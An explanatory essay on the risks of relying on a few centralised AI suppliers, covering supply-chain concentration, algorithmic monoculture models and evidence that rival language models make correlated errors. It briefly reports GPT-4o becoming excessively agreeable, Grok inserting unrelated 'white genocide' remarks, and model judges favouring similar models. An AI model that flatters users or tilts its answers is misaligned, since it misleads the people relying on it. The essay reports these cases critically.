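# Knowledge diversity and technological independence as safeguards against dependence on centralised AI

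## Dependence on centralised AI and the two proposed safeguards

Centralised AI is artificial intelligence that many people and organisations access through a small number of companies, which can change, reprice or withdraw it. Most chatbots and programming assistants work this way. A user's request travels over the internet to a data centre, where a model computes an answer and returns it.

People who worry about relying on centralised AI tend to propose two safeguards. One is knowledge diversity, the range of distinct claims, methods and expertise, human and machine, that a community keeps in use and can draw on. The other is technological independence, the ability to keep a function running without the consent of a particular outside supplier or government. Each proposal combines several claims, some of which can be true even if others are false.

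### How an AI service reaches its user

Suppose a clinic buys booking software that also summarises patients' letters. The software is the application, the only part the staff see. Its maker probably hasn't trained a model, and instead sends each letter to a model company such as OpenAI or Anthropic and pays by the amount of text. The model is an enormous set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training has adjusted until calculations with them produce useful text. Those calculations need a great deal of computing power, and OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of theirs from cloud companies, which rent out machines in large data centres. The machines run on accelerators, which are chips designed for the kind of arithmetic AI needs. Nvidia is the leading designer of these chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them using equipment from the Dutch company ASML, the only maker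 of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) call an organisation "upstream" of another when it supplies something the other needs for its AI work, and call the recipient "downstream". They used more than 13,000 public documents to identify supply, investment, ownership and partnership ties among about 9,700 organisations. The result looks more like a network than a chain, because one company can supply another, compete with it and own part of it. The map leaves out private deals, so the real network has more ties than it shows.

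*Global giants in the AI supply chain* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), describes the largest AI firms, particularly the American and Chinese ones, as expanding into several layers of the supply chain at once.

### How concentrated each layer is

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share of a market. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. American competition agencies treat a market that scores above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured the layers of the supply chain on this scale, with figures as of July 2026.

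| Layer | Leading share | HHI | Equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (top firm) | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | 57% (top firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins memory and logic into an accelerator | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet printing machines | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1.0 |

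Model companies get most of the public attention, but they are the least concentrated of the five layers. Further upstream, China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal required for some chips.

The figure for models is somewhat doubtful because it comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to whichever model the customer picks. Its customers have already arranged to switch between models, so their usage is probably more varied than that of an office with a single subscription. Conversable Economist (2025), an economics blog, quotes a figure of 69 percent for the share of the world's generative-AI revenue that went to OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. The two figures don't show a fall from 69 to 19 percent, since one measures revenue and the other measures traffic on a single platform. Thomas (2026), in *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight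 AI Models*, examines revenue, text volume, downloads and web traffic, and concludes that comparable data for the whole market are hard to find.

The result also changes if one counts countries instead of companies. Akimitsu's index for the nationality of frontier developers rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026 (provisional, based on part of the year), because the United States and China account for nearly all such models. A buyer may therefore be choosing among a dozen companies that are all subject to one of these two governments.

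In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon held 26 percent of the $168 billion cloud market, Microsoft 19 percent and Google 16 percent, according to Synergy Research Group data reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Amazon's share had fallen three points in a year, and Google's had risen three. Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that Google alone owned roughly a quarter, and traces most of Anthropic's computing power to Google and Amazon. A customer who switches from Google's model to Anthropic's may therefore still be using Google's chips.

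Estimates of concentration in AI chip design depend on what is measured. Akimitsu attributes about 86 percent of AI accelerators to one firm, while Epoch AI attributes just over 60 percent of total AI computing power to Nvidia and much of the rest to Google and Amazon. The shares of computing power are also changing. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the total computing power of Google's own chip shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

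There is a respectable case that this dependence is not much of a problem. CCIA (2026) points to sharply falling prices, frequent changes of market leader, and startups that win most of the new revenue from applications. As an industry association, CCIA has an interest in this conclusion, but official evidence partly supports it. The OECD brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports 47 developers of language models for reasoning, coding and similar work in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Over the same period, the quality-adjusted price of using a model fell by nearly 80 percent. The OECD still expects the structural risks to grow, because chips, data and skilled people remain scarce. Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, treats the outcome as open, depending on whether models become interchangeable and whether building them stays expensive.

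Competition addresses only part of the concern. It holds prices down, but the main danger upstream is losing access to an input. Akimitsu uses the standard result that if an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a small percentage rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ times that percentage. When gallium is a tiny fraction of a chip's cost, even a large rise in its price barely changes that cost, but a manufacturer that cannot get any gallium cannot make the chip.

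Market shares alone cannot show how dependent users are on a supplier, because they do not measure how quickly its loss would affect them. If ASML stopped shipping chipmaking machines tomorrow, every chatbot would still work, because the chips already in data centres would keep running, and the damage would build up over years. If a model company closes an account, the application built on its model can stop within minutes, even though the supply of models is among the least concentrated layers of the AI supply chain and the supply of chipmaking machines is among the most.

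### Measuring dependence

Dependence, as the term is used here, is how much a user would lose if a system disappeared or went wrong, given how fast the user could replace it. That makes two quantities: the loss for each day without the system, and the number of days until a substitute works. If the daily loss is *L* and replacement takes *T* days, the damage is roughly *L* × *T*. (Where the loss grows as the days pass, one adds up each day's loss until day *T*.)

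A translator who drafts with a chatbot for convenience would work more slowly without it and might lose €100 over an eight-hour day. If the translator opens an account with a rival service within an hour, the loss is only about €12.

Suppose a hospital where clerks sorted referral letters by urgency bought an AI system for the job, moved the clerks elsewhere and stopped training new ones. If a day without sorting costs €20,000 in delays and overtime, and it takes 90 days to find, train and organise people to do it by hand, the loss is €1.8 million, not counting any harm to patients whose urgent letters were delayed. The translator may well use AI for more hours a day than the hospital does, but the hospital became dependent because it closed the manual process, which increased *T* from an afternoon to 90 days.

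*T* can also grow without anyone intending it to. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers build applications around the quirks of one model and then find them costly to move to another. Switching cloud providers is also difficult and costly, according to Equitable Growth's *The AI Technology Stack* (2025). When a system is available but wrong, *T* must also include the time before anyone notices the error.

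### Five ways dependence can hurt

1. An outage. Something breaks and the service stops. A fault at a cloud company can take down applications whose makers have never heard of each other.

2. Withdrawal of access. The system works, but the supplier or a government bars certain users from it. The suspension of two of Anthropic's Claude models in June 2026 was an event of this kind. The OECD lists selective access and export controls among the risks for countries that import their AI.

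3. A changed price or changed terms. The supplier charges more, retires a model that a customer had built on, or forbids a use it used to allow. Falling prices are less comfort than they seem, because AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, consume far more text per task. The OECD notes that the bill can rise while the unit price drops.

4. An error that all users share. In 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively agreeable. prue (2025), in *AI in Government*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks what such a flaw would do in an adviser to officials, who might hear their own opinions back from every desk at once.

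5. Steering of what users believe. Whoever controls a widely used model can tilt its answers. prue's example is Grok, the model of Elon Musk's company xAI, which inserted remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies to unrelated questions. The post leaves the cause open, and from the user's chair an accident and a deliberate tilt can look alike.

Users notice an outage, a closed account or a higher bill. They may not notice a shared error or a consistent bias, because everyone they would normally compare answers with is getting the same ones. A backup supplier is a good remedy for the visible harms but may do nothing about the hidden ones.

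### Four things that are easy to confuse

Discussions of "diversity" in AI often conflate provider diversity, model diversity, knowledge diversity and technological independence. A user can have any one of these without the others.

Provider diversity means that more than one company can supply the service. For example, a firm might be able to choose among five hosting companies, all in one country and all offering the same open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. If one host goes down, the firm can move to another the same day. But the model makes the same mistakes on every host, and one government order could affect all five. The American military sought a similar kind of backup from the 1960s to the 1980s when, as prue recounts, it required that at least two plants be able to make each critical electronic component. A second plant can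 maintain supply if the first has a fire, but it doesn't help if the design they share is flawed.

Model diversity means having models that behave differently, above all in the errors they make. A hospital might rent two models that read X-rays from one company, which trained them on different patients' scans. The models misread different images, so each can catch some of the other's errors. However, both use the same method, and the company can switch them both off at once.

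Knowledge diversity is a property of a community, and a community can have it while depending on a single AI provider. For example, an institute's economists might come from rival schools and distrust each other's methods, but all run their calculations through one company's model. Their disagreement is useful, but it would not keep the calculations running if the company closed the account.

A ministry gains technological independence if it downloads one open-weight model, installs it on its own computers and orders every office to use it. No foreign supplier can turn the model off, but every office then shares the same errors. The independence is only partial because the ministry will eventually need new chips.

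Products from competing companies may be more alike than their names suggest. Developers often train one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, a practice called distillation. The trained model can pick up the other model's mistakes along with its skills. *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research institute, makes the general point that systems built on nominally different models can still form a monoculture, in which everyone makes a certain kind of decision with what is in effect the same model.

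### The argument for the safeguards

With the terms apart, the case for knowledge diversity and technological independence comes down to five premises.

1. Systems that many users share fail for all of them together.
2. Diverse systems and diverse experts fail separately, so one can catch or replace another.
3. Technological independence removes another party's power to cut a user off.
4. Diversity and independence both keep exit possible when a system turns out badly.
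5. The gain exceeds the cost.

The first premise is almost obviously true for outages. It is harder to defend for errors, because it holds only if simultaneous failures are worse than separate ones, and a shared system may fail less often. A shared system that misjudges two patients in a hundred could be better than ten separate systems that each misjudge five in a hundred.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. If each of two systems is down one day in a hundred, for unrelated reasons, both are down one day in ten thousand. That improvement depends on the failures being unrelated, and much of it disappears if rival models tend to go wrong on the same cases.

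In the third premise, independence always means independence from a particular party. A ministry with its own model no longer depends on the model company, but it still depends on whoever sells accelerators. It must also maintain and secure the system, which the company used to do.

In the fourth, exit requires both an alternative and the ability to switch to it. The hospital in the example had plenty of other vendors available but lacked people who remembered how to sort the letters.

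Whether the fifth premise holds depends on the case, because both the losses and the drawbacks of the safeguards vary. The drawbacks include duplicate systems, weaker models, and staff who keep practising a task that a machine does faster. Some people who work on AI safety would add the danger that more organisations could build very powerful systems. For the translator, insurance against losing the chatbot is worth a few euros. For the hospital, if the 90-day breakdown has a one-in-fifty chance each year, the expected loss is €36,000 a year, excluding harm to patients. That might pay for one clerk, who might not be enough to restart the sorting.

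## When one shared system is worse than many

Suppose 1,000 creditworthy people each apply to ten lenders, and every lender screens applications with software that wrongly refuses 5 percent of such people. If the lenders share one system, all ten refuse the same 50 people, for a total of 500 wrongful refusals. If each lender runs its own system and the errors are independent, there are still about 500 wrongful refusals, but they are spread across about 400 people, nearly all of whom can get the loan from another lender. The chance that all ten systems wrongly refuse a particular applicant is 0.05 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 10 trillion.

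Sharing a system therefore doesn't change the expected number of errors, only how they cluster. Whether clustering does harm depends on what people need from the systems. A borrower needs only one lender to approve a loan, so ten refusals for one person are far worse than one refusal each for ten people. If each error does the same harm regardless of other errors, as with misdirected parcels, clustering makes no difference. Clustering can help when someone needs every approval. If an exporter needs ten offices to clear a shipment, and each office's software wrongly stops 5 percent of shipments, a shared system lets 95 percent through, while ten independent systems let through only about 60 percent.

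### Counting independent judges

Real systems usually fall somewhere between identical and independent. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 when two judges' errors are unrelated and 1 when they always match. Suppose *n* judges estimate the same thing, all with the same typical error, and every pair has correlation ρ. Averaging their estimates is then only as good as averaging a smaller number of independent ones:

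effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from comparing variances. If one judge's error has variance σ², the average of *n* correlated judges has variance σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*, and the average of *m* independent judges has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number.

Ten judges with a correlation of ρ = 0.6 count as about 1.6 independent judges. A hundred count as only 1.66, and no number can count as more than 1/ρ, or 1.67. Even a correlation of 0.1 cuts ten judges to about five. The formula applies to averages and doesn't give the chance that all ten fail on the same case, but it shows that the number of suppliers may be a poor measure of how independent they are.

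### Farms, computers and coincidences

The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a whole crop of one variety. Computer security specialists later applied it to software. In 2003, Dan Geer and six colleagues argued in *CyberInsecurity* that Microsoft's dominance let an attacker who found one flaw reach most of the world's computers.

A shared system can fail widely without being attacked. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks on the same day. Apple and Linux machines kept running. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under an hour and a half, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand. A shared failure can therefore also slow recovery, because everyone needs the same repair staff at once.

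Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against judging algorithms by a quick analogy with agriculture. The analogy suits outages, where one fault stops every copy. It is less informative about a system that ranks job applicants, which may make mistakes while working normally.

Separate failures can also look like a shared one. In mid-November 2026, faults hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the National Security Agency within about a week. According to EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026), the Microsoft outage lasted almost 24 hours and the FAA counted 12,462 cancelled flights on 13 November alone. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the American government said it had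 "zero" indication of a link. The problems seemed to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions. Whittaker (*Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?*, 2026) blames decades of technical debt and underinvestment.

Unrelated events cluster more often than people expect. If 20 large outages a year struck at random, nearly one year in three would contain a calendar week with at least three of them. The November events could still be loosely connected. Grantham-Philips and colleagues note that AI tools are uncovering security flaws, and that rushing to patch them can cause glitches. But that would be a pressure on many separate systems rather than a fault in a shared one, and a second supplier that was also rushing to patch might not have helped.

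### Two firms and one ranking

A shared system can do harm even when nothing breaks. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved this for a simple hiring market in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank them with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm available to both. The human evaluators make independent errors. The algorithm is more accurate than either human, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available.

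Kleinberg and Raghavan found conditions under which two competing firms together make worse hires by switching to a more accurate tool. Under these conditions, for any level of human accuracy, there is a somewhat more accurate algorithm that each firm gains by adopting, whatever its rival does, even though the two firms together would hire better people if both kept their human evaluators.

For example, suppose three candidates are worth 3, 2 and 1. In the Mallows model, a standard description of imperfect rankings, each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a factor *q* below 1, so a smaller *q* means more accuracy. If the humans have *q* = 0.50 and the algorithm has *q* = 0.46, the best candidate comes top in 57.1 percent of human rankings and 59.8 percent of the algorithm's.

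The table gives the average value of one firm's hire, allowing for the random order.

| | Rival uses a human | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a human | 2.241 | 2.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 2.277 | 2.236 |

In both columns the firm does better with the algorithm, so both firms adopt it. The total value of their two hires then falls from 4.483 to 4.472.

The loss comes from the firm that hires second. Adopting the algorithm raises the average value of the earlier hire from 2.429 to 2.472, but lowers the later hire's from 2.054 to 2.000, because the second firm must choose from further down the list its rival has already used. An independent evaluator would assess the remaining candidates afresh and might notice a good one the algorithm had ranked too low. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the result to Braess's paradox in traffic, in which a new road can slow everyone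 down.

The effect in this example is only about a quarter of 1 percent, and it occurs only within a narrow range of accuracy. Two firms that share the algorithm hire better people than two firms with humans if the algorithm's *q* is below about 0.45, and a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does better to keep its human if *q* is above about 0.47. The total is highest, at 4.505, when one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses a human, though the firm with the human would want to switch.

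Kleinberg and Raghavan give another case in which the loss is about 4 percent. With three firms and four candidates, they found only a slight difference, 0.551 against 0.552 per firm. Under Plackett–Luce, a different standard model of ranking, sharing has no effect, because a new ranking of the remaining candidates is no better than the rest of the old one. Their theorem shows that a more accurate shared tool doesn't always improve the overall result, but it doesn't show that the damage is usually large.

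### A market with many firms

The gap can be much wider when there are many firms. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market in which each applicant has a true value, but firms see only an estimate of it that includes some random error. All firms see the same estimate under monoculture, while under polyculture each firm makes its own, with an independent error. Firms make offers to everyone whose estimate clears a cutoff, and applicants accept the offer they like best.

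As the number of firms grows, firms in a polyculture hire almost exclusively the best applicants, even if each firm's estimates are poor and the firms never exchange information. An applicant needs to clear the cutoff at only one firm, so their highest estimate determines whether they get a job. With enough firms, everyone gets at least one lucky estimate, so the luck roughly cancels out and hiring depends on applicants' true value.

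This only works if very large errors are rare enough. Hedden and Raghavan cite later work by Peng and Garg, who proved the opposite for errors with "long tails", meaning that wild overestimates are fairly common. Jobs then go to the applicants who are overestimated most, and with enough firms the best and worst applicants have the same chance of being hired.

Applicants also have reasons to like monoculture. In Peng and Garg's model, an applicant who clears the shared cutoff gets an offer from every firm, so everyone who finds a job gets their first choice. Under polyculture, many successful applicants end up at a firm they like less. Polyculture also rewards sending more applications, which favours people who can afford the fees. Monoculture most clearly hurts strong applicants whom the shared system underrates.

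### People whom every system rejects

A hiring system that is accurate on average can still reject the same applicant at every employer that uses it. Creel and Hellman (2022) make a moral objection to shared systems for this reason in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*. They argue that a single manager who interviews only people wearing purple shoelaces generally doesn't wrong the applicants turned away, however silly the rule. But an equally arbitrary algorithm that screens applicants for most of an industry can shut someone out of that industry altogether. In their view, this systematic exclusion is the moral problem, and it can persist even if the algorithm passes standard tests of fairness between groups.

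*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three companies and ten great candidates. Each company wrongly rejects two of the ten. If all three reject the same two, those two get no job. If the rejected pairs don't overlap, every candidate has at least two companies willing to hire them. Each company's error rate is 20 percent in both cases, so ordinary accuracy figures can't distinguish them.

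*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures how much systems' failures overlap by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. If two lenders each wrongly refuse 10 percent of applicants, and their errors are independent, both will wrongly refuse 1 percent. If the actual figure is 4 percent, the ratio is 4. In the paper's experiments, training systems on the same data generally raised this ratio, but building them on the same base model had mixed effects.

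*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) helps explain when separate models would protect people. Training usually involves some randomness. If an error comes from that randomness, a developer can train several models on the same data and expect some of them to avoid it, but if it comes from a gap in the data, all of the models may make it. For example, if a qualified group makes up 1 percent of the population and a developer draws 300 records at random, there is a 5 percent chance that none of them come from the group. Every model trained on those records may then reject the group's members. Collecting 600 records cuts the chance to about 0.24 percent, while training more models on the original 300 doesn't change it.

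### Does sharing exclude more people?

Hedden and Raghavan reply that, in hiring, monoculture shouldn't leave more people without work. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will miss out however the firms rank them. Even when firms share a ranking, a candidate rejected by one won't necessarily be rejected by all, because higher-ranked candidates take jobs and leave the pool, so someone who ranks second at one firm may rank first at the next.

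As this reply shows, the lending example at the start of this section assumes that independent lenders have more money to lend than lenders with a shared system. The independent lenders served nearly all 1,000 applicants, while those with a shared system served 950. The three-company example similarly assumes more jobs if it ends with two more people in work. If the amount of money or the number of jobs is fixed, changing the screening system mostly changes who misses out.

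A shared system might still be worse if the people who miss out all belong to one group. Hedden and Raghavan show that this could happen whether decision-makers share one algorithm or use several. If every available algorithm ranks some group last, sharing one guarantees that a group gets the worst places, while separate algorithms may rank different groups last. If no algorithm is that biased, a shared ranking can't exclude a whole group, but a combination of several rankings still might. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when every outcome comes from a single ranking.

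For jobs, this is a good answer to the claim that more people will miss out, but it doesn't remove Peng and Garg's concern that a shared system will exclude the wrong people. The answer also depends on places being limited. Diagnosing one patient correctly doesn't prevent another from being diagnosed correctly, so if every hospital uses a model that misses the same rare tumour, more patients go without treatment. Speech recognition is similar, since a program that understands one speaker can also understand the next. Bommasani and colleagues accept that some applicants must fail everywhere when candidates outnumber jobs. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared ranking could concentrate film awards on one actor, and they leave medicine and criminal justice to future work.

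Limited capacity can also disperse AI agents that crowd onto the same choice. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes a simulation in which 50 AI agents chose among 20 freight carriers every day for 30 days. On the first day, up to 76 percent of requests went to one carrier. It couldn't carry all of those loads, so some went to the agents' second and third choices, while its price rose and made newcomers more attractive. Telling the agents how much capacity each carrier had left cut concentration by a third, whereas dividing them among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had no clearly detectable effect.

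### How large the loss can be

Firms that can choose their own source of advice have some protection against a bad shared one. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows this in a more general version of the two-firm model. (This Kleinberg is Robert, and Raghavan's co-author is Jon.) In an equilibrium, where no firm can gain by switching sources on its own, the total value is at least half of what the best possible choice of sources would give, however many firms and sources there are.

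The proof divides the people firms would hire under the best arrangement into two groups. The first group contains those whom earlier firms would already have hired in the equilibrium. If they account for at least half of the best total, the equilibrium total is also at least half, because all of them have jobs in it. Otherwise, more than half of the best total comes from people who would still be available when the firm that hires them in the best arrangement takes its turn. Each such firm could switch to the advice it uses in that arrangement and expect to do at least as well as by hiring that person. Since no firm in an equilibrium can gain by switching, the firms together must already be getting more than half of the best total.

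Kleinberg and colleagues also constructed a market in which the loss comes arbitrarily close to half. It has one excellent candidate, one almost as good, and a huge number who are worth nothing. One shared algorithm always ranks the best candidate first and orders everyone else at random. Another always puts both good candidates near the top, in random positions. If every firm used the second algorithm, both would be hired. But each firm prefers the first because it might get to choose first and hire the best candidate. As a result, the other good candidate is almost never hired.

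The bound holds only if the advice ranks any two candidates correctly more often than incorrectly. If the advice can fall short of this by a factor of 1 − δ, the bound rises from 2 to 1 + 1/(1 − δ)², which is 5 when δ is one half. With no restriction on the advice, the possible loss grows in proportion to the number of firms.

Hedden and Raghavan take the bound as reassurance that monoculture does only modest damage when firms are free to leave it. That seems too generous, because in the worst case society loses half the value of its hires. The far smaller losses in ordinary examples are more reassuring. In the example with three candidates, the best total is less than 1 percent above the equilibrium total. Neither figure applies to firms that cannot choose their algorithm, perhaps because it comes built into software they already depend on.

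### One system made from many

One reply to the critics is that a shared system can use diverse judgements. A central system could collect the firms' estimates, average them and give every firm the result to use in place of its own. Computer scientists call such a combination an ensemble.

Hedden and Raghavan tested this in simulations with 1,000 candidates. They drew each candidate's true value from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and gave each estimate a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. In one version, firms hired one person each, in random order. In another, each firm had ten jobs and candidates had their own preferences among firms. They scored the results from 0, for hiring the worst possible people, to 1, for hiring the best.

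Over 1,000 runs for each number of firms, the ensemble always did best, polyculture came close behind, and an ordinary shared algorithm came last. Under polyculture, the firms together had as much information as the ensemble, but each hiring decision used only one firm's share. Averaging ten independent estimates cuts the standard deviation of the error from 0.5 to about 0.16, and every firm benefits.

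That advantage shrinks quickly if the errors are correlated. With a correlation of ρ = 0.6, averaging ten estimates reduces the error only from 0.5 to 0.4. Polyculture loses some of its advantage over an ordinary shared algorithm for the same reason. Hedden and Raghavan think correlated errors are likely among both people and algorithms.

An ensemble also needs somebody to keep producing separate estimates. If it replaces ten hiring departments and the firms then close them, it has no new estimates to average. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that asking every hiring manager for an opinion could defeat the purpose of building an algorithm. They expect competition to help, because a firm that finds information its rivals lack can hire people those rivals overlook. Even an ensemble that answers the objection about the quality of decisions would still be a single service that can break down or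 be withdrawn.

### Finding out what works

A shared system can also stop learning too early. Suppose a new restaurant is excellent but its first few diners have a bad night. A service that always recommends the restaurant with the best record so far may never send anyone to the new one again, and so never correct its mistake. Several services with separate records might not all make that mistake. Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture.

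They study it as a "bandit" problem, named after slot machines, in which people repeatedly choose between options with unknown success rates. Their model has two options, and everyone starts with the same small sample of results from each. Each person then picks the option with the better record. Under monoculture, everyone sees all earlier results. Under polyculture, people belong to separate groups and see only their own group's results. At the end, an observer combines all the records and tries to identify the better option.

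In simulations with 1,000 choices, the observer failed less often when there were more groups. Hedden and Raghavan also proved that polyculture does better whenever the process runs long enough. If a single group settles permanently on the worse option with probability *p*, given the initial sample, then *k* independent groups all do so with probability *p*ᵏ. If *p* is 20 percent and there are three groups, the chance is 0.8 percent. As long as at least one group settles on each option, the observer eventually has plenty of evidence about both. Kevin Zollman has studied a related effect in networks of scientists.

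Hiring ought to be less vulnerable, since two firms can't employ the same person and some must try candidates lower on the list. Hedden and Raghavan tested this with 100 candidates, 200 rounds of hiring and varying numbers of firms. Polyculture still led to better hires than an ordinary shared system, and it let an observer pick out the best candidates more accurately afterwards. An ensemble that pooled the firms' initial information led to better hires than either, and gave the observer about as much useful evidence as polyculture.

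These results assume that nobody experiments on purpose. Google, Netflix and LinkedIn sometimes show users items that don't have the highest estimated quality, partly to learn about them. Differences in people's tastes, or a few users who ignore the recommendations, can have the same effect. A shared system can therefore explore well if its operator accepts some worse results today to get better ones later. Separate systems explore to some extent even if nobody plans it, which is useful when no one has a reason to run experiments.

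### The assumptions that decide it

Much of this disagreement comes from applying a result about one kind of decision to another. When places are limited and firms can choose their advice, as in hiring, the main objection to a shared system is that it picks the wrong people, and a good ensemble could answer much of that objection. When a person needs only one correct decision and any number of people can receive one, as in diagnosis, a shared system's error leaves people without help that a different system would have given them.

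Whether separate systems are worth their lower accuracy depends on how much extra harm results when all users are wrong at once. In the earlier example, the system shared by ten users misjudges 2 percent of cases, while ten separate systems each misjudge 5 percent. If each error does one unit of harm, and a case that all ten users get wrong does *K* extra units, the shared system does 0.2 + 0.02*K* units of harm per case on average. The separate systems do about 0.5 units if their errors are independent, because they almost never all fail on the same case. They are then the better choice only if *K* is more than 15.

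If the separate systems all fail together in 1 percent of cases, the threshold doubles to 30. At 2 percent, total failure is as likely as with the shared system, and the separate systems also make more errors, so no value of *K* would justify them.

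## Whether rival AI models fail independently

Buying from several AI companies gives a useful second opinion only if their models tend to go wrong on different cases. Software engineers faced the same question long before language models existed, with a method called N-version programming. Different people write separate versions of one program, a computer runs them all, and the system uses the majority's answer. The method is as reliable as promised only if the versions fail independently.

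### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Every program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 finished programs on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

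Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99 percent of the time. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together in about 126 of the million cases. This actually happened in 1,255 cases, and in two of them eight programs failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer once a computer rounds the numbers. The shared faults all appeared at both universities, so the students hadn't simply learned them from the same teachers. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different people to make the same mistakes.

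Using several programs would still have improved reliability. By Knight and Leveson's figures, a program picked at random failed about 702 times in a million, while at least two of three programs picked at random failed together about 37 times in a million. A majority vote among three would therefore have been roughly 19 times as reliable as a single program, although with independent failures it would have failed only about once in a million cases. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work by Hatton, who also concluded that several versions can help even if their failures are related.

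### Rival models with the same wrong answers

Different language models can miss the same questions, and they can also give the same wrong answer to a question they miss. Giving the same wrong answer is worse for anyone who takes a vote among models, because that answer may win.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer, using 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong options at random. For 349 models on another set of questions, most with ten options, the corresponding figures were 42 percent and 13 percent.

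Random picking is a weak comparison, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. A maths question might include the answer people get if they drop a minus sign. But the questions alone can't explain why some pairs of models matched far more often than others. Pairs from the same company matched 2 to 7 percentage points more often, other things being equal, and pairs of accurate models matched more often than pairs of weak ones. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions they both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. A customer who used one to check the other would have learned almost nothing from their agreement.

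A different difficulty is that accurate models agree a lot simply because both are usually right. If two models are each right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this by measuring agreement beyond chance:

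similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models in the example agreed on 91 percent of questions, their similarity would be 0.5. The full measure also distinguishes between different wrong answers and accounts for each model's confidence. Goel and colleagues applied the full measure to 130 models, comparing each one only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

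The tests themselves might explain part of this trend. The questions that good models still miss may be ambiguous or have a wrong official answer, in which case every good model will be marked wrong for the same response. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty isn't the main reason.

Similar mistakes also make it harder for one model to check another. Goel and colleagues had a large model from the Qwen family mark answers without an answer key. It accepted 71 percent of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67 percent of those from a large Llama model, even though the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, 51 percent to 41. More generally, the judging models gave higher marks to models that resembled them, after allowing for accuracy.

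### Tests on newer models

The models in those two studies are now old. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a smaller group of 15, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.53 within a company and 0.46 across companies. On harder questions the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. By the formula for the effective number of judges, nine models from one company, with a correlation of 0.53, would be equivalent to 1.7 independent models, and nine from nine different companies, with a correlation of 0.46, would be equivalent to 1.9.

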